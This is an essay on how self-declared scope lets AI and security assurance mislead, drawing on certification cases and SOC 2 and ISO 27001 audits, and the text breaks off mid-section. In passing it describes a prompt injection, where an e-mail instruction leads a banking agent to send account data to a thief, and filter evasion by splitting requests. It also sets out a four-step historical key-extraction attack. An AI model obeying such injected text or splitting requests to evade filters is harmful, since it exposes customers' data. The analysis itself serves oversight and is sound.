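# Self-declared scope as a loophole in assurance of general-purpose AI

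## What assurance is and what its scope consists of

Assurance means checking a claim about a system or an organisation against stated criteria, so that other people can rely on the result. Examples include financial audits and safety certification of lifts. No assessment covers everything, so each has a scope, which is the set of systems, parts of the organisation, uses and risks it covers, and the period of time it applies to. The condition of anything outside the scope does not affect the assessor's finding.

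The scope of an assessment is often self-declared, meaning that the organisation under assessment chooses it or proposes it to an assessor who accepts it. This is not wrong in itself, but it allows scope narrowing, which means leaving out something that bears on the claim readers take the assessment to support. There is unusually wide scope for such omissions with a general-purpose AI model, which can do many distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Assessments of these models will soon be more common, since six AI companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

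### Who claims, who checks, who relies and who pays

Accountants have the most settled definition of the roles in assurance. The *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), a manual from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for people who check companies' sustainability reports, requires three parties. A responsible party answers for the subject being checked, a practitioner checks it, and intended users rely on the outcome. For an AI model, these would be the developer (the organisation that builds the model), the assessor, and a mix of customers, insurers, investors and regulators. Assurance depends on having these intended users. If a consultant tells a company how ready it is for an audit and nobody else will rely on the advice, the IAASB does not normally count the work as assurance.

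The IAASB assumes that the responsible party, here the firm under examination, will often hire the practitioner who examines it. The people who rely on the result usually take no part in negotiating the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models, reports that AI assessments are generally done under bespoke, confidential contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

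Assessments also differ in who does the checking and at whose demand. In a self-assessment the developer checks its own claim. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, calls this a first-party activity, and keeps the label even where an outside consultant does the work under the developer's control. An attestation, in the accountants' sense, is an auditor's opinion on claims that management has made; a SOC 2 report on a software company's controls is an example. Certification is a third party's statement that something meets a standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security. (ISO uses "attestation" more loosely, for issuing any statement of conformity, so that certification becomes attestation by a third party, as Gaia-X's *Certification* glossary entry has it.)

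A regulatory assessment is one that a law requires. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, gives as examples the EU AI Act's conformity assessments for high-risk systems and the yearly independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act imposes on very large online platforms. A self-assessment can also be regulatory. For example, Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own work) to produce impact assessments.

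The British government's usage is broader still. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the term whether a developer, a deployer or an outside firm does the work. Readers therefore cannot infer from the word alone that an assessment is independent, or from its independence that its scope is broad. Bogen, in the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools but has the auditor measure one specific bias metric. The results can be compared between firms but are poorly suited to finding unanticipated forms of discrimination. Bogen also counts the power to decide which systems an inquiry includes as part of independence, so an outside assessor who may examine only what the developer selects has already lost some independence.

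### Five questions that fix a scope

A true certificate can still mislead. In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield sells the same language model as a public chat app and through an API, which lets other firms build the model into their own software. An assessor tests the app and correctly certifies that it refuses requests for help with fraud. A bank sees the certificate on Larkfield's website and builds a customer-service agent on the API. Nobody has lied, but most of the refusals came from a filter that Larkfield applies to the app and not to the API, so the bank lacks the protection it thought it was buying.

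The gap between what the assessor covered and what the bank took for granted opens up under five questions.

| Question | What the assessor covered | What the bank assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Which system and version? | The chat app, spring version, filter on | The model behind the API, current version |
| Which parts of the organisation? | The team that runs the app | Everyone who can alter or copy the model |
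| Which uses? | Conversations with members of the public | An agent that reads account data and sends messages |
| Which risks? | Requests for help with fraud | Fraud, and leaks of customer data |
| Which period? | Three weeks in March | The length of the bank's contract |

The official definition is much less detailed. *Scope Of Attestation*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, uses ISO's wording and defines scope as the range or characteristics of the objects that an attestation covers. This is accurate but of little help to someone drafting a scope. Bogen asks assessors to disclose at least the version they examined. Brundage and colleagues want a certification to specify the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the model, all of which the bank would have needed.

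Brundage and colleagues call the bank's mistake an abstraction error, which means treating a part, or a simplified picture, as if it were enough to judge the whole. A favourable finding about one system can be true and still mislead people who take it as representative of the company.

### Scope is neither criteria nor depth

Criteria are what the assessor requires. For example, Larkfield's app might have to refuse at least 95 of 100 test requests about fraud. Depth is how thoroughly the assessor tests. An afternoon with a stock list of prompts is shallower than a month spent trying to trick the app. Either can be made stricter or laxer without changing the scope. Even if experts had spent a month attacking the chat app and held it to a demanding pass mark, the bank would have learned nothing about the API.

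Auditors describe depth as limited or reasonable assurance, with reasonable assurance giving more confidence. The IAASB allows both in a single report for different pieces of information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, an auditor works for a few weeks, mostly through an API, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the highest, verification is continuous and designed to catch deliberate deception. Scope also widens at higher levels, and by the third, everything the company does is presumed to be in scope. This is a sensible design, but other schemes don't necessarily link depth to scope, so a very deep audit under them can be very narrow.

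Scope and criteria are hardest to separate when it comes to risks. If a standard has no requirement about leaks of customer data, the assessment leaves out that risk whether or not anyone wrote down an exclusion. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021) warns that companies often use their own criteria, and that this gives management more opportunity for bias. Choosing their own scope gives them the same opportunity.

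### What "within its defined scope" does to a claim

Most assurance claims about a system carry a condition, stated or implied. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a process devised for the US Department of Defense, includes the condition in its standard top-level claim. That claim is that the system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve what its makers intend and pose no unacceptable risk over its whole life.

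An assurance claim is, in part, a claim that the system's risk is acceptable in every situation in scope. Removing situations from the scope weakens the claim, because establishing it for the larger set also establishes it for the smaller one, but not the reverse. If no situations remain in scope, the claim is true of any system, however bad.

Suppose a developer has four products and an assessor considers five kinds of risk in each, which makes twenty pairs of product and risk. If the system fails on two pairs, the claim that it passes on all twenty is false. If the developer excludes those two from the scope, the claim covers only the remaining eighteen and is true, even though the system has not changed. A developer that expects a failure can therefore obtain a true certificate by either fixing the problem or excluding it from the scope, and excluding it will usually be cheaper.

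Several weak claims also cannot be combined into the strong one. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that two teams examine separately. Penetration testers, who attack software to find its weak points, check only for familiar flaws in applications, while a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither team checks whether a doctored image or sensor signal could make the AI steer the robot into something. Both findings may be correct and the robot may still be dangerous, because the danger lies in the interaction between the AI and the machinery, which neither team's scope covered.

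### One model, many products

Kapusta and colleagues make the assurance of a fielded military system depend on its continuing to operate within scope, a condition that an armed force at least has some power to enforce. They also ask developers to document foreseeable misuse alongside expected use, so the scope covers more than the uses the designer intended.

Nobody has that degree of control over a general-purpose model. The maker of a blood-pressure monitor knows what the device is for, but the developer of a language model sells access to firms that will decide later what to do with it, and some of those uses will not have occurred to anyone when the assessor draws up the scope. Because of this downstream use, meaning use by people or firms other than the developer, several researchers whom Bogen surveys favour open-ended exploration for general-purpose technology, since a narrow question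 presupposes that one knows which harm to look for.

The object under assessment is also hard to define. Brundage and colleagues point out that a leading developer maintains successive checkpoints of a model, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Even when the model stays the same, its behaviour depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it, and a developer can add a tool or relax a filter at any time. They think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

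A gap in the assurance of a developer's model also weakens the assurance of companies that use it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. Larkfield's bank could hire an excellent auditor of its own and still be exposed to problems in the parts of the model that nobody had audited.

### Honest limits and misleading ones

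Every assessment needs limits, so a limited scope is not suspicious in itself. The most obvious reason for limits is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lightest level of assessment costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level around $1 million or more, though both estimates are very uncertain. Auditing ten systems separately at the lightest level would therefore cost $3 million to $6 million, less any savings from shared work. An assessor who spreads a fixed budget over all ten will examine each one less closely.

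Expertise is also scarce. Judging whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists whom an auditing firm may have to subcontract. Some material is confidential for good reason. A developer has to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), privacy law limits who may see certain data, and in biosecurity even the test questions may be unsafe to publish. Other systems, such as the developer's payroll software, are separate from the model, and someone choosing a chatbot doesn't need an auditor's opinion on them.

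A broad scope also has drawbacks. Bogen notes that open-ended assessments are harder to defend as rigorous, and that their flexibility lets an institution avoid the topics that would embarrass it most. A narrow measurement can trigger a specific legal duty. The IAASB treats an engagement that covers only a company's water and effluents as ordinary, and that scope is enough for a reader who wants to know about those topics.

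Brundage and colleagues propose that the audit report list its exclusions and the reason for each, such as resource constraints, inapplicability or denial of access. The reasons are useful information, but an exclusion can mislead even when the reason for it is good. If Larkfield's assessor left out the API because the money ran out, knowing that does not help the bank. The better test is whether the exclusion removes something that the reader's conclusion depends on.

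Applying the test means writing down the conclusion, supposing that the excluded thing is in as bad a state as it plausibly could be, and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The bank concludes that its agent will refuse to help fraudsters. That conclusion holds even if Larkfield's payroll software is in terrible shape, but it fails if the API has no filter. Whether storage of the model weights matters depends on the conclusion. Someone who concludes only that the app refuses fraudulent requests can ignore it, but someone who concludes that Larkfield's model is of little use to fraudsters cannot, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filter. The result depends heavily on what counts as plausible. If one may suppose anything at all, every exclusion fails, and people will disagree about how bad something might be when no assessor has looked at it.

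The answer also depends on who reads the certificate and what it discloses. A parent who wants to know about the app on a child's phone may learn something from the same certificate that the bank should have ignored, at least until the next update. If the words "does not cover the API" had appeared on the front of the certificate, a careful bank would have concluded less from it, and the exclusion would not have misled the bank. Putting the same words in a confidential annex would have made no difference.

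## How security certification draws the line around a product

A security certificate seldom covers the whole product. The testing laboratory assesses only the components inside a system boundary, and a buyer's safety may depend on something outside it, as the bank's safety depended on Larkfield's filter. Certifiers of security products have worked this way for decades, and researchers have documented several of the resulting failures in detail.

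Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace the difficulty to the Ware Report, a 1970 report on military computers by a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware. The task force doubted that tests could establish the integrity of a boundary well enough to let an uncertified part run inside a certified system, and it advised more caution for more sensitive information. Later schemes still certified parts of systems, because certification is expensive. Murdoch and colleagues hope that manufacturers spend the money on the components that most need assurance, but they think economic pressure leads them to certify whatever is most expedient.

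### A password check outside the encrypted drive

Around the beginning of 2010, the German security firm SySS showed that it could read encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston without the password. Some of the drives were certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) lists SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition and Verbatim's Corporate Secure FIPS Edition as certified and affected, and the affected Kingston models as uncertified. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* describes all of them as certified at Level 2, so the two articles agree only that the SanDisk and Verbatim drives were certified.

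SySS opened the drives without breaking their encryption. Schneier's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* reproduces a press account of the method. A program on the owner's Windows computer checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive a string of characters that gave access to the files. The string was the same for every password and every drive of that type, so SySS wrote a small tool that altered the program in the computer's memory to send the string whatever the user typed.

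Route Fifty reported that NIST, which had issued the certificates, replied that the weakness appeared to be in the software authorising decryption, not in the module it had certified. NIST added that it was investigating whether to change the certification process. Verbatim also told customers that the problem was in the application on the host computer, not in the device. Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates, while Kingston recalled its drives.

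NIST's defence is only partly convincing. The public vulnerability record for the SanDisk drives, Vulners' *PRION:CVE 2010 0224*, attributes the fault to checking passwords on the host computer. But a companion record, Vulners' *PRION:CVE 2010 0225*, lists another fault, which is that a fixed 256-bit key opens the drive. Bruneau (2010), in *Secure USB Flaw Exposed*, reports a colleague's finding that this was the encryption key used inside the drives, and that every drive had the same one because this made manufacturing easier. A shared key that opens every drive is a weakness in the drives themselves. If the drives had also checked the password themselves, a modified program on the computer would have been far less useful to a thief.

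A person who buys an encrypted drive wants to know whether someone who finds it can read the files, but the certificate covered only the module. Buyers could understandably miss the difference, since SanDisk and Verbatim put "FIPS" in the product names and an Infosecurity Magazine headline described the drive itself as NIST-certified. FIPS 140 certification reports are public, as Murdoch and colleagues note, so a diligent buyer could have looked for the boundary. It is less clear whether the reports for these drives said plainly that the password check happened outside it.

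### A certified strongbox with uncertified software

A more demanding certificate would not necessarily have caught the problem. The IBM 4758 had the most demanding one available, FIPS 140 at Level 4. It was a hardware security module, an add-on card that stores a bank's cryptographic keys and limits what the bank's own staff can do with them. Anyone who tried to cut it open had to get past layers of tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

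The evaluators examined the hardware and its core software, but not the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the program loaded on top. The CCA decided which operations a staff member could request, and was supposed to stop any one person from obtaining the most sensitive keys.

Murdoch and colleagues explain how one person could do so anyway. The card supported an old cipher, DES, with 56-bit keys, and a stronger one, triple-DES, with 112-bit keys made of a left and a right half. Triple-DES encrypts with the left half, decrypts with the right half, and encrypts with the left half again. If the halves are identical, the decryption cancels the first encryption and leaves ordinary DES, which keeps the card compatible with older equipment. Because an attacker can find a 56-bit key by trying all 2⁵⁶ possibilities, the CCA blocked the export of a 112-bit key encrypted under a 56-bit one.

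The attacker got round this rule in four steps:

1. Have the card generate two 56-bit keys.
2. Find the value of each by brute force, which took two days in 2001.
3. Join them as the left and right halves of a 112-bit key. The CCA did not tie halves together, so the card accepted the result as a strong key.
4. Export the bank's other 112-bit keys under this key, and decrypt them.

This takes at most two searches of 2⁵⁶ keys each, whereas guessing a genuine 112-bit key could take 2¹¹² guesses. The attacker never touches the mesh, so even a flawless Level 4 evaluation would not have kept banks from losing their keys.

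### Windows 2000 and its assumed network

A boundary can exclude circumstances as well as components. In the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the target of evaluation is the exact version and configuration of the product tested. The security target is the document that describes the product's security features and the claims made for it, sometimes by adopting a ready-made set of requirements called a protection profile. Environmental assumptions are conditions about people, premises and networks that the evaluators take for granted. An Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly the evaluators checked the claims.

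The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book, an American scheme whose ratings people had also misread. At a National Academies workshop, a panelist said of the Orange Book's C2 rating that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 in October 2002. Microsoft (2002) announced that the certification covered the "broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system", and quoted a Gartner analyst who thought such certification should be a top criterion for all software purchases. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) said that Microsoft had "heavily touted" the result.

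US certifiers completed the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002) four days before the announcement. The certificate it describes covered three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on listed hardware. The evaluators assumed "a relatively benign environment", in which all the information was equally sensitive and every user had clearance for that level. They also assumed trustworthy, competent administrators, controlled premises, and a network under one management and one set of security rules.

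The assumption about the network narrowed the claim the most. Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security*, a guide to running the certified configuration, repeats it from the security target: any other system Windows communicates with must be under the same management and constraints, and no requirement deals with trusting external systems. A computer on the public internet exchanges data with strangers' machines, so the certificate did not cover a use that many buyers wanted Windows for.

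The best-known criticism of the Windows EAL4 result is *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, in which Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued that an assurance level is useless to a buyer who does not know the requirements behind it. In Shapiro's example, a program that reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 and still be no help to someone who needs it painted black. The requirements for Windows came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which was written for well-managed, non-hostile users and "inadvertent or casual" attempts to breach security. For ordinary buyers, Shapiro wrote, this meant they should not connect the machine to the internet, use e-mail on it, or install software from anyone they did not completely trust.

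Shapiro's other criticism, that an EAL4 evaluation is a review of paperwork that need not examine the software at all, is weaker. According to the National Information Assurance Partnership, the laboratory, SAIC, ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and wrote further tests for areas it thought Microsoft had missed or covered poorly. The complaint about scope still holds, however, because SAIC tested against the requirements in the security target, which did not deal with hostile strangers on the internet.

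Shapiro concedes that the profile Microsoft chose was the most complete one then standardised for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-like systems such as Linux were no better in this respect. Someone who wanted a certificate for an internet-connected operating system could not simply have asked Microsoft to use a more suitable existing profile.

The certifiers can argue that they hid nothing and that the fault lies with careless readers. Their report lists the assumptions, disclaims any government endorsement and offers no warranty. Microsoft's own guide for administrators states that Windows provides effective security only in the defined environment. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, grants that Shapiro has the general idea but complains that people often overstate what the Common Criteria and its levels show about a product's security.

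This successfully defends the certificate's accuracy, but it does less to defend Microsoft's announcement, which described the real-world scenarios and left out the benign environment. The technical documents were also hard to interpret. In the mailing-list reply *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) discusses a passage of the protection profile that mentions a "moderate level of risk", and attributes such wording to "grade inflation" by a community worried about making assurance look impossibly hard. The certifiers' report warns that users may try to bypass the controls, while Microsoft's guide says authorised users are expected to cooperate. Even a buyer who read everything would have had to work out what kind of attacker the evaluators had in mind.

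### Card terminals and a borrowed name

In the British "Chip and PIN" system, a shopper puts a bank card into a terminal and types a PIN. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, bought two of the most widely used terminal models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Visa had approved both, and the Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the UK banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation.

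Visa's rules gave manufacturers four ways to qualify. They could show, for example, that planting a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. Both terminals, an Ingenico and a Dione, protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well. But the PIN and the card details travelled unencrypted along a line between the card and the terminal. On the Ingenico, a bent paperclip pushed through a hole in a rear compartment could reach that line. Reaching it on the Dione required a 0.8 mm drilled hole and a 4 cm needle. For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, the researchers tapped a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN.

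Unlike the bank card module, the terminals failed on something the evaluators were supposed to check. Both sets of requirements covered PIN-capturing bugs, and APACS's explicitly required the terminal and card reader to resist a tapping device. A narrow scope cannot excuse that result, and the industry mostly defended itself on other grounds. VeriFone (2008), which owned the Dione brand, replied that the hardware had passed the Visa specification then in force and that the company knew of no failure in the system. For Visa, Dunn (2008) wrote that the paper contained nothing new to the company about the terminals' security, and questioned how much work the attacks took. APACS thought tampering was harder than the researchers had described and said that UK cases were minimal. The researchers pointed to two criminal cases in which the defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums.

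The boundary still matters because it helps explain why the requirement was so hard to meet. If the card and terminal had encrypted the PIN, tapping the line between them would have been much less useful. British banks had issued cheaper cards that could not do this, saving perhaps $1 a card across 70 million accounts, by the researchers' estimate. They also went on accepting magnetic stripes, which made copied cards useful to criminals. A laboratory evaluating only the terminal could change none of this. Drimer and colleagues doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could physically protect the line, since a criminal might slip a thin circuit board into the card slot. They had not built such a device.

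An industry insider told the researchers that the requirements for individual modules met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody told the designers how their module fitted into the overall security. The designers might have learned this from the documentation, but it ran to 726 pages of core specification, 2,126 pages on testing and another 810 from Visa. VeriFone defended itself by writing that terminal hardware was "only one piece" of a merchant's security. That is true, and it is a good reason not to treat approval of the hardware as assurance that the merchant's whole system is secure.

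The name on the approval was also misleading, because a shopkeeper could hardly be expected to know that "evaluated" did not mean "certified". The UK Certification Body, which the intelligence agency GCHQ runs, told the researchers that nobody had certified either terminal under the Common Criteria. It explained that anyone may use the published criteria to evaluate a product, but only certification requires an official body to confirm that the security target is valid and the testing appropriate. It objected that the researchers' draft would mislead readers by discussing the terminals and the certification scheme together. GCHQ had, however, approved the protection profile, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researchers show that Chip & PIN machines are vulnerable to attack*.

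Disclosure was much worse here than for Windows. APACS would not name the laboratory or release its report, and VeriFone cited a non-disclosure agreement. APACS said it knew of no credible evaluation method that made reports public, but GCHQ said the Common Criteria required publication for certification. Cardholders could not choose which terminal a shop used. Murdoch and colleagues report that banks cited certification as evidence against customers who disputed withdrawals, often without disclosing the reports, so the customer's expert could not find out the limits of what the laboratory had checked.

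Testing under the British scheme at first concentrated on the PIN entry device. UK Finance's *card terminal security and accessibility* describes a later extension to the full payment terminal.

### A model without its filters and tools

An AI model reaches its users as one component among several, like the encryption module in a drive. Suppose Larkfield's model on its own refuses 70 of 100 test requests about fraud, and the app's filter blocks 26 of the 30 that the model would have answered. The app then stops 96 requests and meets a pass mark of 95, while the API, which has no filter, stops 70 and fails. If a scope statement names only "Larkfield's model", the reader cannot tell which figure applies.

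The effect of leaving a component out of a test depends on what the component does. A filter that only blocks output cannot make a model more helpful to a fraudster, so a model that passes this test without the filter should pass with it. Tools usually add risks that a test without them would miss. The bank's agent reads account data and sends messages, so an instruction hidden in a customer's e-mail might get it to send that data to a thief. The bare model has no account data to leak and no means of sending it. An assessor who can test only one configuration and wants a cautious result should therefore switch the filters off and connect the tools.

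As with the robot that two teams examined separately, the danger may come from how the parts interact. In the attack on the bank card module, the CCA permitted every request, and the attacker did the damage by joining two weak keys into one that looked strong. A fraudster might similarly split a request into innocent-looking pieces that the filter approves one at a time and the model then assembles. Murdoch and colleagues wrote in 2012 that there was no general technique for reasoning about systems whose components are not equally trustworthy. Such reasoning is unlikely to be easier with language models, because nobody can write down in advance everything a model will do with a given input.

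A developer can also narrow the claim through the assumptions behind it, as in the Windows security target. Someone can check an assumption that the deployer keeps the filter on, but assuming that users act in good faith excludes fraudsters from an assessment of fraud.

The Ware Report distinguished design certification, which establishes that a product's safeguards work as intended, from installation certification, which establishes that they are present and operating where the customer uses them and that the customer's procedures support them. Murdoch and colleagues class FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria as design certification only. An assessor at Larkfield can likewise certify the design of a model with its filter. But somebody has to examine the bank's own system to learn whether the filter is running there, whether all traffic to the model passes through it, and who can turn it off.

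## How security audits draw the line around an organisation

A well-designed product gives little protection if the company running it is careless, so buyers of online services also want assurance about the company. They commonly ask for an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. ISO 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system (ISMS), which is the policies, people and procedures an organisation uses to find and handle its security risks. SOC 2 is an attestation by accountants for companies that provide services to others, such as cloud hosts. In both schemes, the organisation being assessed proposes the boundary of the assessment, and outsiders have limited grounds for objecting.

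### Scope in ISO 27001

Clause 4.3 of ISO 27001 requires an organisation to set the boundaries of its information security management system (ISMS). *ISO 27001 Certification* (Tamura, 2025), a guide from the audit firm Schellman, quotes what the organisation must consider, including the internal and external issues that affect its security, the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and the interfaces between its own activities and those of other organisations. The clause does not prescribe how wide the boundaries must be, so an ISMS may cover one product, one business unit or everything the organisation does.

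Tamura recommends starting from the data that customers expect the organisation to protect, then including the systems and teams that handle it. This will probably produce a scope that customers would recognise. But Tamura also thinks it reasonable to build the first information security management system around a single product if a customer has asked for that, and notes that an organisation may shrink or expand its scope between assessments. A customer who checked the scope two years ago therefore needs to check it again.

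A second document, the statement of applicability, lists the controls the organisation considers necessary inside the boundary. It must also justify leaving out any control in Annex A, the standard's own catalogue. The reference site ISO27001security quotes a note in the rules for certifiers under which a certified organisation might use no Annex A controls at all. Such an organisation may have designed equivalents, but this still means that two companies with the same certificate can have quite different protections.

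A reader therefore needs both the certificate and the statement of applicability. For example, the certifier BSI lists a certificate for D2L, which sells learning software. Its scope covers the systems behind D2L's learning platform and the hosting of customers' data in the Brightspace cloud. The scope also cites version 3.4 of a statement of applicability dated 5 June 2026. A school that wants to know which controls D2L chose has to get that version.

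The *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 27006:2020 + ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021) is a form on which an accreditation body records whether the certifiers it supervises follow the rules, including those on scope. (ISO replaced the underlying edition in 2024, so details may have changed.) The applicant states the scope it wants, and the certifier may decline the application. If the certifier accepts, it must confirm that the client has dealt with clause 4.3, that the client's risk assessment reaches the edges of the scope, and that the client has addressed any service that lies partly outside the scope, such as a database it shares with another organisation. The staff who make the final decision must know enough to verify that the scope is appropriate.

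The certifier's powers mostly concern whether the boundary is coherent. Suppose Larkfield seeks a certificate for its API service and leaves out the research cluster where it trains new models. Model weights pass from the cluster to the API, so the certifier can insist that Larkfield include this connection in its risk assessment, but that is much less than auditing the cluster. The certifier could argue that customers, as interested parties, expect Larkfield to protect the weights everywhere, but Larkfield only has to consider their requirements when it sets the boundary. If Larkfield keeps the narrow scope, it can truthfully advertise its certificate to people who will assume that all its models are secure.

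British officials have warned about this since at least 2014, when CESG's *Cloud security guidance* (2014), from the government's information-security authority at the time, told readers that the certified organisation can specify the scope and that they should check it. The National Audit Office's *Guidance for audit committees on cloud services* (2024) adds that ISO 27001 is a management standard, not a security standard, and does not guarantee an organisation's security. So even a company-wide certificate mainly gives assurance that the company has a system for managing its risks. (ISO 42001, a similar standard for managing AI, also leaves the organisation to set the boundary.)

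### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the security executive Zeltser traces an earlier version of the same problem to SAS 70, a standard that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued in 1992. SAS 70 let auditors report on a supplier's controls that could affect its customers' financial statements. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial controls, public companies needed evidence about their suppliers, and SAS 70 reports became the usual evidence. Buyers then began to ask for these reports as evidence of security, and suppliers advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although SAS 70 was neither a certification nor a security standard.

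SAS 70 was badly suited to certifying security because it had no fixed list of controls. The supplier chose which controls to put forward, and the auditor evaluated only those. *SOC 2 Scope*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, describes the resulting criticism that companies could present what they did well and omit areas that raised concerns, without disclosing what they had left out or why. The research firm Gartner called the widespread misuse "deceptive and harmful". Chris Schellman, who had led more than 500 SAS 70 audits, pointed out that the industry was using the standard for something it was never built to do. This is a fair defence of SAS 70, though not of the suppliers that advertised it as a security certificate.

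The AICPA replaced SAS 70 with three kinds of report, including SOC 2 for security. It introduced the trust services criteria, a common set of requirements in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management has to describe the system and sign an assertion that the description is fair. As the Journal of Accountancy explained in 2011, the auditor then gives an opinion on the description and on whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 1 report covers only these points, as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period.

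SOC 2 made it harder to hide a weak control inside a service. According to Sensiba, a company may choose which services to include, but it must include all the relevant components of each one it chooses. The auditor judges whether the boundary is appropriate and whether management has presented it accurately. The auditor can therefore object if a payroll company's description omits the salary database. But if the company describes its payroll service accurately and also sells an insecure expenses app, the auditor has no obvious reason to demand a report on the app.

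Management also chooses which of the five categories to include, and it can leave out subcontractors' work, a practice known as the carve-out method. Sensiba reports that most SOC 2 reports use this method, so a company that runs its software on Amazon's servers will usually exclude Amazon's controls. The AICPA chose to allow this in SOC 2. In another AICPA examination, which covers an entity's whole cybersecurity programme, management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that a third party performs, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022). Rules for payment cards and for US government cloud services also give companies less choice about what to include.

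Zeltser mainly objects that the audited company still defines the system boundary and picks the auditor. Software companies have an incentive to exclude their weakest processes and to choose an audit period that avoids known problems, while auditors who keep clients happy win repeat business. Zeltser bases this on the structure of the scheme and on conversations with other security chiefs, and doesn't name companies that have done it. The incentives are plausible, but companies also have a reason to resist them, because a large customer may read the report closely and reject it if it omits the service they are buying.

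### A SOC 2 report on an AI evaluator

METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting autonomously. It holds sensitive information from other organisations, sometimes including the existence of an unreleased model. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 SOC 2 report by the audit firm Insight Assurance, and METR has posted it on its website. Its scope can be described by answering the five questions that the bank should have asked about Larkfield.

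| Question | Inside the scope | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | The Production Inspect Action Platform, on which METR runs evaluations of AI models | Developer sandboxes, non-production accounts, Amazon's hosting services |
| Which parts of the organisation? | People and procedures that directly support the platform | Those that support it only indirectly |
| Which uses? | Submitting and monitoring evaluations, and retrieving results | Work that staff do outside the platform |
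| Which risks? | Those under the security category | The further criteria for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy |
| Which period? | 1 August 2025 | Every other date |

METR wrote the description, selected the criteria, identified the risks and listed the controls. Insight Assurance concluded that the description met the AICPA's requirements and that the controls were suitably designed. That conclusion was conditional on METR's controls operating effectively and on Amazon guarding its data centres and destroying old hardware. METR reviews Amazon's SOC 2 report once a year, but Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon.

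Most of these limits look reasonable for a small organisation. Leaving out Amazon is normal, and Amazon has its own auditors. The sandboxes are a harder case. Suppose an AI company lends METR an unreleased model and concludes from the report that the model will stay secret. If the sandboxes were insecure, that would be true only if no information about the model ever reached them. METR says it keeps development and testing logically separate from the live platform, which should help. But Insight Assurance assessed only the design of METR's controls, so the AI company would have to ask METR whether the separation works in practice.

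The choice of categories also limits what an audit covers. METR describes several ways of protecting collaborators' information, such as code names and short retention periods, but Insight Assurance did not assess METR against the confidentiality criteria. The security criteria deal with unauthorised access, so they cover much of what a collaborator would worry about, but they do not cover whether METR's evaluation results are correct.

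Insight Assurance signed the report on 16 December 2025, four and a half months after the date it covers. Between those dates, METR moved its main internal service from an older system, Vivaria, to Inspect Action. METR disclosed the change, and a prospective partner can ask about it.

The disclosure is much better than for the card terminals, whose evaluation report nobody outside could read. The opening pages name the platform, the date and the exclusion of Amazon, and the exclusion of the sandboxes follows soon after. But Insight Assurance restricts the report to METR, its users and partners, and certain others who understand how such systems and controls work. A casual visitor to METR's website can download it even if they are not among these intended readers. A visitor who remembers only that METR "has SOC 2" retains almost none of the information in the table.

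### Georgia Tech's score of 98

Insight Assurance could at least compare METR's description with a real platform. In another case, the US government accused Georgia Tech, a research university in Atlanta, of reporting a security score for a system that did not exist.

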